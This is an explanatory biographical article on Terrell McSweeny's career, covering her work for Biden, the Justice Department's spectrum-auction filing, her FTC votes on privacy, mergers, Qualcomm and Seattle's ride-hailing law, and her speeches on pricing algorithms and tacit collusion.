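# Terrell McSweeny's career in government and private practice

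## From Biden's Senate staff to nomination to the Federal Trade Commission, up to April 2014

Terrell McSweeny is an American lawyer who sat on the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) from April 2014 to April 2018. She now practices at the law firm Covington & Burling, where she advises clients on antitrust, consumer protection and technology regulation, according to the firm's profile, *Terrell McSweeny*. Before joining the FTC, she worked for Joe Biden for about seven years, in the Senate and then in the White House, and spent about two years at the Antitrust Division of the US Department of Justice.

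The FTC and the Antitrust Division share enforcement of American antitrust law. The FTC brings civil cases and enforces consumer protection law. The Antitrust Division reviews mergers and brings civil cases, but it can also prosecute crimes such as price fixing, an agreement between competitors on what to charge. William Baer led the Antitrust Division during part of McSweeny's time there. In *Reflections on Antitrust Enforcement in the Obama Administration*, a speech to New York lawyers, Baer (2014) reported that the division's prosecutors had filed 339 criminal cases and secured $4.2 billion in criminal fines since January 2009.

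Much of the FTC's power comes from Section 5 of the FTC Act, which bans unfair methods of competition and unfair or deceptive acts or practices. The ban on deception covers false advertising and scams. The ban on unfair methods of competition reaches further than the Sherman and Clayton Acts, the main antitrust statutes, and lawyers have long argued over how much further. The Supreme Court took a broad view of the FTC's discretion in 1972, but in the 1980s courts began to reject cases that the agency brought on this basis. On 23 October 2013, while McSweeny waited for confirmation, eight Republican members of Congress asked the FTC to publish clear guidance on Section 5, according to the National Law Review's *Republicans Press Federal Trade Commission (FTC) to Establish a Clear Standard*.

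Up to five commissioners run the FTC. The president nominates them, the Senate confirms them, and no more than three may belong to one party. Each seat has a seven-year term with fixed dates, so a person who fills a vacancy serves only the rest of the term.

### Campaigns, law practice and the Senate

McSweeny first worked in the Senate at 16, as a page running errands for senators. In *Statement of Terrell McSweeny* (2013), her opening remarks for her confirmation hearing, she said that job sparked her interest in public service and recalled watching Senators Dole and Byrd, a Republican and a Democrat, work together. She holds degrees from Harvard and Georgetown University Law School. According to *Senate Committee Votes on Nomination of FTC Commissioner Terrell McSweeny* (2013), a client note from the law firm Kelley Drye, she worked on Al Gore's presidential campaign in Nashville in 2000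 and was deputy policy director of Wesley Clark's campaign in Little Rock in 2004.

She was also an associate at the law firm O'Melveny & Myers, but the dates are uncertain. The official FTC biography doesn't date her degrees, her time at the firm or her Senate posts. Kelley Drye put O'Melveny before her political career, which, read strictly, means before the Gore campaign. But another law firm's note, Crowell & Moring's *Terrell McSweeny Confirmed as Fifth FTC Commissioner* (2014), dates her work with Biden from 2005, so she could equally have practiced law between the Clark campaign and the Senate.

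McSweeny worked for Biden as counsel on the Senate Judiciary Committee, where she worked on criminal justice, domestic violence, women's rights, judicial nominations, immigration, civil rights and innovation. She also served as his deputy chief of staff and policy director in the Senate, managing the development of his domestic and economic policy and his legislative initiatives. The biography mentions no bills from these years, so her influence on any particular law is unclear.

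McSweeny was Biden's issues director during the 2008 general election. According to the announcement of her next job, which the political blog DemConWatch (2008) reprinted that November, she had advised three presidential candidates. Two were Gore and Clark, and the third was presumably Biden, who had run in that year's primaries. P2008's *Obama-Biden Transition Project* also lists her as a member of the transition's health-care policy group.

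### The White House, January 2009 to February 2012

McSweeny's White House titles were Deputy Assistant to the President and Domestic Policy Advisor to the Vice President. According to her FTC biography, she advised both Obama and Biden on health care, innovation, intellectual property, energy, education, women's rights, criminal justice and domestic violence.

Her work with the Middle Class Task Force, a group of cabinet secretaries and senior economic officials that Biden chaired, is the best-documented part of the job. According to the White House's *About the Middle Class Task Force*, its members could speed up administrative reforms, propose executive orders and draft legislative proposals, but they could not enact anything. The White House's *A Strong Middle Class Blog* (2009) lists McSweeny at a session that February with Larry Summers, the president's chief economic adviser, and Peter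 Orszag, the budget director.

She wrote for the same blog, mostly to explain and promote the administration's plans. In *A Strong Middle Class Blog*, McSweeny (2009) reported on a July roundtable about small businesses' health care costs. In another post, she explained that buyers on a health insurance exchange, a regulated marketplace for individual policies, would get help according to their income, and that insurers could not turn people away for existing illnesses or discriminate by age. She also backed a 2009 bill on sick leave, the Healthy Families Act, which would have guaranteed seven paid days a year to people whose employer had at least 15 workers.

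In these roles she advised and advocated, while the president and Congress decided what became law. The public record does not show which proposals, if any, began with her. It does show a consistent interest in household finances, and in 2013 she told senators that the economic security of the middle class had been the focus of her career.

### The Antitrust Division and the spectrum filing

In 2012 McSweeny moved to the Antitrust Division as Chief Counsel for Competition Policy and Intergovernmental Relations. Baer counted her among his front-office team in his January 2014 speech, but her official biography mentions no prosecution or merger suit that she worked on. Her best-documented work there is a policy filing that the Department of Justice (2013) sent to the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) on 11 April 2013. Baer and McSweeny were among its twelve signatories, and she later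 told senators that she had helped draft it.

The FCC licenses the radio frequencies, or spectrum, that mobile carriers need. It had asked for comments as part of its first comprehensive review since 2003 of its policies on how much spectrum one carrier could hold. The Antitrust Division's lawyers began with the usual argument for auctions, that the bidder who will pay most for a license is normally the one who will do most with it. They then explained why this can fail when a bidder already has market power. Such a bidder values a license both for its "use value", the revenue from serving customers with the new spectrum, and for its "foreclosure value", the profit it protects by keeping the spectrum away from a rival who would otherwise improve its service and force prices down.

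Suppose a small carrier could earn $100 million from a license and a large one only $70 million, but the large carrier would lose $50 million of existing profit if the small one got it. The large carrier will then bid up to $120 million and win, even though it has a less valuable use for the license. The extra $50 million is profit the large carrier keeps by avoiding competition, and it doesn't benefit customers.

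The Department of Justice considered this more than theoretical because carriers' spectrum holdings differed. Frequencies below 1 gigahertz travel further and pass into buildings more easily, which makes rural coverage cheaper. According to FCC figures, the two leading carriers held 78 percent of this low-frequency spectrum, while the two smaller national carriers, Sprint and T-Mobile, had virtually none. The department therefore recommended rules, announced before an auction, to ensure that the smaller national carriers had a chance to buy some.

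They conceded that large holdings bring efficiencies, since under some conditions twice the spectrum carries more than twice the traffic. But they argued that these gains taper off as holdings grow, and that the FCC should weigh them against the risk of foreclosure. Although they preferred to judge mergers one at a time, they wanted fixed rules for spectrum holdings. A carrier's bid for one license depends on which others it expects to be allowed to keep, so uncertainty about the limits distorts the bidding, and reviewing every winning bid afterwards would be slow.

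Within two weeks, AT&T's general counsel, Wayne Watts, wrote to the FCC that such rules would "rig" the coming auction in favor of Sprint and T-Mobile, according to Next TV's *AT&T Accuses DOJ of Advising FCC to Rig Spectrum Auctions*. The Justice Department held to its position. Tom Wheeler, who became the FCC's chairman later in 2013, proposed reserving some spectrum for carriers that did not already hold a third of the low-band frequencies in a market, according to Next TV's *DOJ Reiterates Support for Low-Band Auction Rules*. The decision belonged to the FCC, and the Antitrust Division could only make a recommendation. McSweeny was one contributor to that recommendation, which went out under Baer's authority.

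### Nomination and hearing, June to September 2013

Obama nominated McSweeny to the FTC in June 2013 to fill the seat that former chairman Jon Leibowitz had left in February. The law firm Jones Day's alert *President Makes Nomination to Fill Vacant Federal Trade Commission Seat* called her "not well known in antitrust circles" and therefore hard to predict. The firm thought Republican senators might assume that she would back the Democratic chairwoman, Edith Ramirez, in more aggressive enforcement, and might be slow to approve her. It also took her health-care work as a sign that the FTC would keep focusing on that industry.

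The Senate Commerce Committee heard McSweeny on 18 September, together with Michael O'Rielly, a Republican nominee to the FCC. In her prepared remarks, she called the FTC's mission nonpartisan and promised to continue its tradition of making decisions collegially and seeking consensus. She singled out as a priority protecting the people most often targeted by scams and deception: seniors, veterans, children and people in financial distress. She described competition in conventional terms, as a source of better prices, more choice and innovation, and took no position on any disputed point of antitrust law.

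Her answers on privacy were more specific. She told Senator Ed Markey that she was interested in working with him on protections for teenagers, who are not covered by the federal children's privacy law. That law requires companies to get a parent's consent before collecting personal information online from children under 13. She also said that most people know little about how their information is collected and used online and, according to the law firm Kelley Drye, expressed frustration with the industry's efforts to regulate itself. The firm's lawyers concluded that online advertising and a universal "Do Not Track" system would probably become priorities for her.

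The sharpest exchange concerned the spectrum filing. John Thune, the committee's senior Republican, asked whether she or her colleagues had studied how limits on bidding affected participation in earlier FCC auctions. She said she had not. The trade journalist Eggerton, in *McSweeny*, quoted her explanation that the filing was competition "advocacy" and that the Justice Department was "merely an expert in competition", with no claim to expertise in auction design. This fairly described the Antitrust Division's role, but it was a weaker answer on the substance. The filing's signatories had recommended auction rules, suggested that these might include weights or caps, and reasoned about how bidders would respond, which was the point on which Thune wanted evidence.

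At the same hearing, O'Rielly said he was wary of any limits on bidding. An AdWeek journalist called O'Rielly "hands off" and McSweeny "hands on", according to Benton's *O'Rielly, McSweeny Face Senate Commerce Committee*. McSweeny's label rested on the spectrum filing and a remark that the FTC should proceed judiciously with whatever tools it has, which is weak evidence that she held a theory of regulation.

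### Committee approval and the Senate vote

The Senate Commerce Committee approved her nomination by voice vote on 12 November 2013. In the committee's *Rockefeller Statement on Commerce Committee Approving McSweeny's FTC Nomination*, its chairman, Jay Rockefeller, praised her policy background and urged the full Senate to move with the same vigor. The Senate took another five months to act. Lindsey Graham, a Republican senator, was threatening to block all confirmations until the administration met his demands over the 2012 attack in Benghazi. Next TV's *Fifth FTC Commissioner To Get Nomination Vote* also attributed delays in her nomination to the budget fight and the 2013 government shutdown.

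The Senate confirmed McSweeny on 9 April 2014 by a vote of 95 to 1, with four senators absent. David Vitter, a Republican from Louisiana, cast the only vote against her. In the very short debate printed in the Congressional Record's *Nomination of Terrell McSweeny to Be a Federal Trade Commissioner* (2014), Tom Harkin, a Democrat, called the vote long overdue and praised her qualifications, and nobody spoke against her.

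Despite the lopsided result, McSweeny's arrival changed the balance of power at the FTC. Since Leibowitz's departure, the commission had had two Democrats, Ramirez and Julie Brill, and two Republicans, Maureen Ohlhausen and Joshua Wright. Jones Day pointed out that official action required a majority of the sitting commissioners. With four commissioners, that meant three votes, so Ramirez needed at least one Republican, and the FTC could not act on a 2 to 2 split. Three votes were still enough with five commissioners, and McSweeny gave the Democrats their third. Republican senators may have minded less than Jones Day expected because her arrival restored the 3 to 2 balance that had existed before Leibowitz left.

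McSweeny took the oath on 28 April 2014. She filled the remainder of a term that had begun in September 2010 and had a little under three and a half years left.

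## Votes and cases as a commissioner, 2014 to 2018

McSweeny's term ended on 25 September 2017, the date the FTC (2014) had announced on her first day, but she stayed for seven more months. The FTC Act lets commissioners remain until a successor takes over. In December 2017 an FTC spokeswoman said that McSweeny planned to stay, especially because three seats were already empty, according to Competition Policy International's *US: FTC's McSweeny to step down* (2018). Some sources give 2017 as the end of her service, probably because they confuse the end of her term with her departure.

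### From five commissioners to two

The Democrats' 3 to 2 majority lasted a little over a year. Wright left in August 2015 and Brill in March 2016, and nobody replaced them. By September 2016, only Ramirez, Ohlhausen and McSweeny were left to testify before the Senate, as Senator Jerry Moran recalled in the Senate Commerce Committee's *FTC Stakeholder Perspectives* (2019). Ohlhausen became acting chairman on 25 January 2017, according to the FTC (2018). Ramirez left that February, which made McSweeny the only Democrat after almost three years in the majority.

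The FTC then had only two members, McSweeny and Ohlhausen, for over a year. A majority required both votes, so each could block any complaint, settlement or court brief the other wanted.

In her resignation message, *Statement of Commissioner Terrell McSweeny* (2018), McSweeny said she was proud that she and Ohlhausen had cast more than 500 unanimous votes together. But two commissioners can only act unanimously, and the total leaves out any proposal that one of them dropped because the other would have opposed it. The total is better evidence that they kept the agency working than that they agreed on policy.

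When Trump became president, he could legally remove McSweeny only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. The Supreme Court struck down this protection for commissioners in June 2026 in Trump v. Slaughter, according to Mayer Brown's *Supreme Court Overturns Independent Agency Removal Protections* (2026).

On 16 April 2018, McSweeny announced her resignation, effective 28 April, which would leave Ohlhausen as the only commissioner. Two antitrust lawyers, Calkins and Villafranco (2018), asked in *Can A Single FTC Commissioner Constitute A Quorum?* whether Ohlhausen could then take formal action by a vote of 1 to 0. According to the law firm Hunton (2018), which gives McSweeny's last day as 27 April, the Senate confirmed five new commissioners on 26 April, with Joseph Simons taking her seat. The question soon became less urgent because Ohlhausen was the only commissioner for just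 a few days.

### Privacy and connected devices

McSweeny's law review article *Consumer Protection in the Age of Connected Everything* (2018), which began as a February 2017 speech, discusses everyday objects that connect to the internet, from toothbrushes to thermostats. There were 15.4 billion such objects in 2015, about twice the number of people on Earth.

Her first concern was that these devices weaken the usual way of protecting privacy, which is to tell people what a company collects and let them choose. A device without a screen may have nowhere to display a notice. Companies also track people from one device to another, and data brokers combine the results into profiles, which they sell mostly to advertisers. McSweeny wanted companies to get consent before collecting sensitive information and to give people more chances to opt out of other collection. She conceded in a footnote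 that this would probably require legislation.

Poor security was a separate problem because it can harm people who never bought the device. Attackers can take over thousands of home routers or cameras and use them to flood a website with traffic until it fails. The owner of a hijacked router might notice only a slower connection and not bother to fix it. At one American university, hackers slowed the campus network by programming more than 5,000 devices, including light bulbs and vending machines, to search for websites about seafood.

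McSweeny argued that "good security is good for business", citing surveys in which people gave privacy and security as reasons not to buy connected devices. But her router example is a stronger argument for regulation than for relying on customers' preferences, because if the damage falls on strangers, buyers have little reason to pay for a safer router and manufacturers have little reason to make one.

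She also thought buyers needed to know how long a device would receive security updates. Someone who expects an ordinary thermostat to last ten years will reasonably expect the same of a connected one. Manufacturers should either say how long they will support a product or support it for as long as customers reasonably expect.

McSweeny wanted the FTC to work with specialist regulators, such as those for medicines, aircraft and cars, but considered a comprehensive federal law on privacy and data security the surest way to set standards. She also proposed that the FTC discuss "ethics by design" with industry, in which companies would build in safeguards such as testing, explainable decisions, good data and remedies for harm. She developed her views on algorithms and artificial intelligence in other speeches.

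#### Turn and InMobi

McSweeny used two settlements to show how the FTC was already enforcing people's choices. Turn, a digital advertising company, told people in its privacy policy that they could prevent targeted advertising by blocking or limiting cookies, the small files that websites store in a browser to recognize it later. But Turn kept tracking people who did so, using an identifying code that Verizon Wireless added to its customers' mobile traffic. The code let Turn recognize a phone even after its owner had deleted the cookies.

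The consent order barred Turn from misrepresenting how it tracked people or how much they could control that tracking. Turn also had to offer an opt-out that worked and link prominently from its home page to an explanation of its data collection. The FTC gave final approval in April 2017, when McSweeny and Ohlhausen were the only commissioners, so the order needed both their votes.

InMobi, a mobile advertising network, said it tracked people's locations only if they had agreed, but it also inferred the locations of people who had refused. Its software compared the Wi-Fi networks near a phone with a database of network locations. According to the FTC, InMobi tracked hundreds of millions of people without permission, including children.

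Under the 2016 settlement, InMobi had to get people's express consent before collecting their locations, delete the data it had collected without permission and submit to independent privacy audits for 20 years. The court order set a civil penalty of $4 million but suspended all except $950,000 because of the company's finances. Turn paid nothing. The FTC generally could not fine a company for a first violation of Section 5, but it could seek penalties under the children's privacy law, which it accused InMobi of breaking. This gap in the FTC's powers supports McSweeny's argument that the agency needed a new law as well as more cases.

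The FTC's power to act against weak security was also less certain than her article might suggest. She cited its January 2017 complaint against the router maker D-Link as a prominent example of enforcement. That September, a federal judge dismissed the claim that D-Link's security was unfair under Section 5, because the FTC had not identified anyone the flaws had actually harmed, but let some of the claims that D-Link had deceived customers proceed.

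#### Lenovo

The two remaining commissioners disagreed over the Lenovo settlement of September 2017. Lenovo had sold laptops with a preinstalled program called VisualDiscovery, which showed pop-up advertisements for products similar to those a person was viewing online. To do this on encrypted websites, the program intercepted and read the traffic between the browser and the site, including any passwords and bank details. It also replaced the sites' security certificates with its own and protected them with the same easily guessed password on every laptop, which left users open to attack.

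Lenovo agreed to get customers' consent before installing this kind of software and to run a security program, with outside audits, for 20 years. It also paid $3.5 million in a parallel settlement with 32 states.

McSweeny and Ohlhausen both voted for the settlement and supported charging Lenovo with deception for failing to disclose that the software intercepted traffic. In a separate statement, McSweeny argued that the FTC should also have charged Lenovo with hiding the pop-up advertisements and the effect on people's web browsing. Ohlhausen thought these might annoy customers, but that failing to disclose them was not deception. McSweeny's approach would have given companies a broader duty to tell buyers about unwelcome features. She had only one of two votes, so she could either refuse the settlement or accept it without the extra charge.

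### Qualcomm and the drug-company mergers

On 17 January 2017, three days before Trump took office, the FTC sued Qualcomm, the leading maker of the chips that connect phones to mobile networks. Ramirez and McSweeny voted for the complaint and Ohlhausen voted against it.

Qualcomm also owned patents that every phone maker needed, whichever company's chips it used. The FTC alleged that Qualcomm refused to sell chips to phone makers unless they first accepted its patent terms, and that this let it charge more than the patents were worth. If a fair royalty were $5 per phone, for example, a manufacturer might agree to pay $12 because it couldn't risk losing its supply of Qualcomm chips. It would then owe Qualcomm the extra $7 even on phones with a rival's chip, making the rival's chip $7 more expensive to use. The FTC also alleged that Qualcomm refused to license these patents to competing chip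 makers and gave Apple rebates in return for exclusivity.

Ohlhausen said the legal theory was flawed and lacked economic and factual support. She also objected to filing the case on the eve of a new administration. Ramirez left less than four weeks later. A vote after that would probably have tied 1 to 1, and the FTC would not have sued. But with McSweeny still on the commission, Ohlhausen lacked the votes to drop the case. The FTC won at trial in May 2019, but the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, reversed the decision in August 2020, finding that Qualcomm had not violated antitrust law.

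Critics have focused more on her merger votes. In *Big Tech's Top Picks to Lead DOJ Antitrust Division* (2021), the Revolving Door Project, a group that tracks links between government and business, wrote that McSweeny approved several "big pharma mergers", including ones involving Pfizer, Actavis and Abbott. The group did not name the deals or describe their conditions. The table lists four deals from her tenure that fit the description.

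| Deal | Year of FTC settlement | What the companies had to give up |
|---|---|---|
| Actavis and Forest Laboratories | 2014 | Rights to four drugs |
| Pfizer and Hospira | 2015 | Four drugs, including an antibiotic and a chemotherapy drug |
| Abbott and St. Jude Medical | 2016 | Two lines of medical devices used in heart and artery procedures |
| Abbott and Alere | 2017 | Two lines of rapid medical tests |

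The two Abbott deals involved medical devices and tests, so "pharma" is a loose description. In all four cases, the FTC allowed the merger only after the companies agreed to give up products. Where both companies sold or were developing the same product and few other rivals existed, the FTC made them transfer one version to another company. This preserves competition in those products if the buyer succeeds, but it does not address the concern that a larger company may have more bargaining power or do less research overall.

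The criticism is therefore fair as an objection to settling merger cases this way, but misleading if "approved" is taken to mean that McSweeny let the deals through without conditions. She also voted to block mergers. In February 2015 the FTC voted 3 to 2 to challenge the merger of Sysco and US Foods, the two largest American food distributors, and the companies abandoned it after losing in court. Ohlhausen and Wright voted against the challenge, so the majority needed McSweeny's vote as the third Democrat.

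### The brief against Seattle's ride-hailing law

In November 2017 McSweeny voted for a court brief about a 2015 Seattle law, and that brief drew more lasting criticism than any of her merger decisions. The law let independent contractors who drove for taxi companies and services such as Uber and Lyft bargain collectively over their pay and other contract terms. The city council reasoned that more stable working conditions would help drivers provide safe and reliable service.

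Employees can bargain through a union because antitrust law exempts organized labor. Independent contractors normally count as separate businesses, so bargaining together over pay is price fixing. The US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, sued Seattle on this ground. The city relied on the "state action" doctrine, under which federal antitrust law does not stop a state from replacing competition with regulation. A city can use this defense only if the state has clearly authorized it to replace competition in this way.

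Washington State let cities regulate the entry, licensing, fares, routes and safety of for-hire vehicles, and adopt other rules to ensure "safe and reliable" service. The legislature also said it wanted cities to be able to do this without antitrust liability. A district judge found this sufficient and dismissed the Chamber's antitrust claim.

The U.S. Department of Justice and FTC's *Brief for the United States and the Federal Trade Commission* (2017) urged the Ninth Circuit to reverse that decision. Its main argument was that passengers buy rides in one market and companies buy drivers' services in another. The state had let cities limit competition in the first market but had not mentioned drivers' pay. Under Supreme Court precedent, the loss of competition must be the "inherent, logical, or ordinary result" of the powers the state has given. According to the brief, bargaining over pay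 did not follow from a power to regulate fares and safety.

The lawyers compared the case to one in which a state's power to regulate electricity rates did not protect a utility's program for supplying light bulbs. If "safe and reliable" were enough, they argued, Seattle could let tire makers fix the prices they charged taxi companies, because good tires also make rides safer. They said the state's general statement about antitrust liability was not enough either, since a state cannot make anticompetitive conduct lawful merely by declaring it so. They took no position on whether the drivers were employees.

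The FTC approved the brief 2 to 0. The announcement (FTC, 2017) quoted only Ohlhausen, who said Seattle had exceeded the authority the state gave it. McSweeny appears never to have published her own reasons, so it is unclear whether she opposed bargaining by drivers or only thought the state had not authorized it.

Two weeks later, the economist Marshall Steinbaum (2017) criticized the brief in *The Feds Side Against Alt-Labor*. He called the lawyers' neutrality on the drivers' status disingenuous, because collective bargaining is price fixing only if the drivers are not employees. But Seattle's law applied only to independent contractors, so the lawyers could treat the drivers as contractors without deciding whether Uber had classified them correctly.

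Steinbaum's economic objection was more serious. When a few companies do most of the hiring, they can keep pay low by hiring fewer people than they would in a competitive market. Collective bargaining can then raise both pay and employment. He argued that courts should examine the effects of such bargaining instead of treating it as automatically illegal. He also pointed out that the agencies had chosen to act against the drivers' bargaining and not against Uber, which sets the fares for drivers it calls independent businesses.

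These points are reasons to question the FTC's decision to file a brief, since nobody had required it to take part and it could have opposed other uses of the state action doctrine. They don't show that Washington State had authorized Seattle's law, which was the only question the brief addressed.

*The Courage to Learn* (2021), by the American Economic Liberties Project, an anti-monopoly group, called McSweeny's vote "the deciding vote", according to The Intercept's *Behind Big Tech's Crackdown on the Right*. This is accurate in that the FTC could not have joined the brief without her, but Ohlhausen's vote was just as necessary, and the Justice Department could have filed on its own. McSweeny could have kept the FTC's name and authority off the brief by voting no, but she probably could not have prevented the filing.

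The Ninth Circuit ruled in May 2018, shortly after she left. It agreed that the state had not clearly authorized drivers to fix the fees they paid for ride referrals, according to Justia's *U.S. Chamber of Commerce of the United States v. Seattle* (2018). The judges also thought the doctrine required the state to actively supervise the bargaining, and found that it did not. The government's lawyers had taken no view on that point. The court upheld the dismissal of the Chamber's separate claims under federal labor law. Washington, the state whose intentions were in dispute, sided with Seattle. It joined 13 other states and the District of Columbia in supporting a rehearing in the *Amicus Curiae Brief of the States of Washington and California*, but the court declined to rehear the case.

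## Her arguments on pricing algorithms and artificial intelligence, 2017 and 2018

In *The Challenge of New Technologies at a Time of Transition*, a December 2016 talk to communications lawyers, McSweeny (2016) said that people tend to overestimate algorithms and artificial intelligence because the tools are so powerful. She called them "far from infallible" and asked how the law should protect human agency as technology gets smarter.

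In *Algorithms and Coordinated Effects*, a speech at Oxford University on 22 May 2017, McSweeny (2017) discussed concerns about pricing algorithms, which set or recommend prices using data on demand, costs or rivals' prices. Companies could use them to fix prices, to coordinate without an agreement, or to charge some customers more than others.

### Price fixing carried out by software

The Justice Department had already brought an algorithmic price-fixing case in 2015, against two retailers that had aligned their pricing algorithms to raise the price of posters online. Ordinary price-fixing law covered the case because people had made the agreement and used the algorithms only to carry it out.

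McSweeny was concerned that software could make such agreements more common and harder to detect. A cartel has to notice when a member secretly undercuts the others, change the agreed price when costs or demand change, and avoid attention from the authorities. An algorithm can monitor every member's prices and adjust its user's prices within moments. The conspirators then have less need to keep talking, which leaves fewer messages and meetings for investigators to find.

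### Tacit collusion and the prisoner's dilemma

Tacit collusion is harder for the law to deal with. Rivals keep prices high by watching and matching one another, without an agreement, and American courts generally treat this as legal. McSweeny drew on *Virtual Competition*, a 2016 book by the professors Ariel Ezrachi and Maurice Stucke, to describe two ways algorithms might encourage tacit collusion. Several competitors might use pricing software from the same supplier, or their separate algorithms might each drift toward higher prices.

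She explained the danger with the prisoner's dilemma, in which each party does better by acting selfishly but both end up worse off than if they had cooperated. Suppose two fuel stations each earn $100 a day when both charge a high price and $60 when both charge a low one. A station that undercuts the other earns $150 a day until its rival responds. If the rival takes a week, the station gains an extra $350, which it would lose only if the low prices then lasted more than about nine days. If the rival's software responds within an hour, the station gains about $2 and then loses $40 a day. Neither station then has much reason to cut its price, so prices can stay high without the two ever communicating.

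In McSweeny's view, customers benefit when companies fail to solve this problem. People can process only so much information and react only so fast, so companies often compete hard even in markets where coordination would be more profitable. Antitrust law also deters coordination, since executives who collude can go to prison. Faster software with more data might let companies coordinate without breaking the law.

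American officials sounded more relaxed. In their note for *Algorithms and Collusion*, a June 2017 OECD roundtable for governments of mostly rich countries, they wrote that antitrust law regards price responses to competitors as generally procompetitive. This is compatible with McSweeny's argument, because a quick response helps customers once a rival has cut its price, but a rival that expects one may not cut its price at all.

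McSweeny said that concerns about algorithmic tacit collusion were still largely theoretical. For the theory, she cited a 2015 economic model by Bruno Salcedo that produced prices close to those of a monopoly. Salcedo assumed that companies can decode their competitors' algorithms, so they know how a rival's program will respond to a price cut and whether it will follow a price increase. In one version of the model, companies could hide their algorithms but chose not to. But working out a rival's rules from its prices alone may be much harder in a real market than the model assumes.

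Her other evidence came from a Wall Street Journal article about European fuel stations. The Danish company OK had hired a software developer, a2i Systems, in 2011 after a decade-long price war. In a pilot study, stations running the software averaged 5 percent higher margins. McSweeny pointed out that buying such software is not in itself an antitrust violation, and that the higher margins did not prove coordination. The software might instead have helped OK charge more to customers who would pay more. The figure also covers only OK's stations, and a test for coordination would need to include its rivals' prices.

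### Price discrimination

Price discrimination means charging customers different prices according to what each will pay. The head of a pricing-software company had told the Journal that its product made more money from people who don't care about price and gave some back to people who do. McSweeny objected that this works just as well on people who care a great deal about price but cannot practically shop elsewhere.

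She also thought price discrimination could help customers. In her example, a screening costs the cinema $20, and Hannah would pay $14 to see the film while Emily would pay $8. If the cinema charges $14, only Hannah comes and it takes in $14. If it charges $8, both come and it takes in $16. Neither amount covers the cost, so the cinema won't show the film. If it can charge Hannah $14 and Emily $8, it takes in $22 and both of them see it.

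The answer changes if the screening costs the cinema $15. It could then charge everyone $8 and make a profit of $1. Separate prices would raise the profit to $7, but the extra $6 would all come from Hannah, and nobody new would see the film. McSweeny similarly argued, more generally, that pricing algorithms would certainly increase price discrimination, and that whether this was good for customers would depend on the market and the algorithm.

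The FTC has since demanded that Delta, Uber, Target and several other companies explain how they use personal data to set individual prices and workers' pay, according to Law360's *FTC Probes Delta, Uber, Others Over Data-Driven Pricing*.

### Mergers, Section 5 and the limits of antitrust law

McSweeny opposed a ban on pricing algorithms. She compared algorithms' contribution to the economy with that of the printing press, and thought customers would usually benefit from companies responding faster to market changes. She asked for more research into whether the software was leading to coordination, and under what conditions.

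If research confirmed the danger, she wanted enforcers reviewing mergers to be more aggressive about "coordinated effects", the risk that a merger makes it easier for the remaining companies to coordinate. A merger that reduces four sellers to three, for example, leaves each with fewer rivals to watch. If pricing software already makes it easy to track and match rivals' prices, a merger that once looked harmless might be enough to end serious price competition. The government can act on this risk without proving that anyone has agreed on prices, but merger review can't address coordination in markets where no companies are merging.

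In *The Implications of Algorithmic Pricing for Coordinated Effects Analysis*, an October 2017 article for the magazine Antitrust, McSweeny and the lawyer Brian O'Dea wrote that the FTC's Section 5 power over unfair methods of competition might be "the only current tool" against individual cases of algorithmic collusion. The Sherman Act, which the Justice Department uses against cartels, requires an agreement, and there may be none when two programs converge on the same high price.

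They also argued that personalized prices could change how agencies assess mergers. Agencies often estimate how many of one company's customers would otherwise buy from its merger partner. An average across all customers can hide a group for whom the two companies are especially close rivals. McSweeny and O'Dea used political views as an example of what might distinguish such a group, because nobody would normally expect those views to matter in a merger review.

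Suppose 20 percent of a company's customers see its merger partner as their second choice, an average that might not worry an agency. The share could be 80 percent among conservative customers, who make up a fifth of the total, and 5 percent among everyone else. If the merged company's software can identify conservatives, it can raise prices for them alone. McSweeny and O'Dea accepted that looking for such groups would mean more work for the government and the companies. It would also make mergers riskier for companies, since each additional group is another market in which an agency might find harm.

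A case against Amazon has given some support to their view of Section 5. The FTC challenged Project Nessie, an algorithm that it said raised prices where Amazon expected other retailers to follow. In September 2024 a federal judge let the claim go ahead. But according to *The Algorithmic Antitrust Paradox*, by the economic analyst Sethi, the judge treated Nessie as the conduct of a single company, which the FTC Act covers only if the company had anticompetitive intent. That condition could exclude the case McSweeny found hardest, in which a program arrives at high prices that nobody intended.

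Sethi argues instead that the Sherman Act already covers algorithmic tacit collusion, leaving no gap for Section 5 to fill. In Sethi's view, courts tolerate ordinary tacit collusion for practical reasons: similar prices may only reflect similar costs, and a judge can't sensibly order a company to ignore its rivals' public prices. Sethi says software removes both difficulties, because experts can read the code or run it in a simulated market to see whether it punishes price cuts, and a judge can order the company to remove only that feature. But the simulation would have to closely resemble the real market, and companies would surely dispute whether it did. Many courts and scholars still think antitrust law doesn't reach this kind of collusion.

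### Whether algorithms collude without instructions

McSweeny most wanted researchers to find out whether increasingly autonomous software tends to reach collusive prices without being programmed to do so. The question has become more pressing as the software has spread, especially in housing, ride-hailing and online retail, as Fisher (2025) described.

In simulations, learning programs that repeatedly set prices against one another can reach collusive outcomes. These programs try different prices and favor those that have earned the most. *Homogeneous Algorithms Can Reduce Competition in Personalized Pricing* (Jo, Creel and colleagues, 2025) lists several theoretical papers that found such collusion.

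Evidence from real markets is scarcer, but some comes from a study of German fuel stations, *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (2024), by the economist Stephanie Assad and three co-authors. They had no record of which stations used pricing software, so they inferred it from sudden changes in how stations set prices. Adoption raised margins only at stations with local competitors. Where two or three stations shared a market, margins rose only if all of them adopted the software.

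This helps address McSweeny's doubt about the Danish pilot. If the software worked only by charging more when drivers cared less about price, stations without competitors should have gained too. The pattern suggests that the software weakened competition, but it doesn't show whether the programs learned to do so on their own or followed rules someone had written.

A shared supplier is another possible explanation. Harrington (2024) notes that fuel prices can change several times a day, often jumping and then falling gradually, which gives station owners a reason to buy outside software. The German Monopolies Commission, which Harrington quotes, pointed out that a supplier might welcome a collusive effect because higher profits make its algorithm more attractive to buyers.

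McSweeny was less worried about collusion when every customer sees a different price. In November 2018, she argued in *Antitrust enforcers need reinforcements to keep pace with algorithms* that conspirators in that situation can hardly tell who is cheating on their agreement, so they can't punish cheaters and the agreement is unlikely to last.

Jo and colleagues found that competition can weaken without punishment. In their model, two companies sell the same product, and each uses an algorithm to predict whether a customer will pay the full price or needs a discount. Suppose each algorithm correctly identifies 80 percent of the customers who would pay in full. If the algorithms' mistakes are independent, 36 percent of these customers get a discount from at least one company. If both companies use the same algorithm, they make the same mistakes, and only 20 percent get one. Sharing an algorithm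 also hurts customers who won't pay the full price, because when one company wrongly denies them a discount, the other does too.

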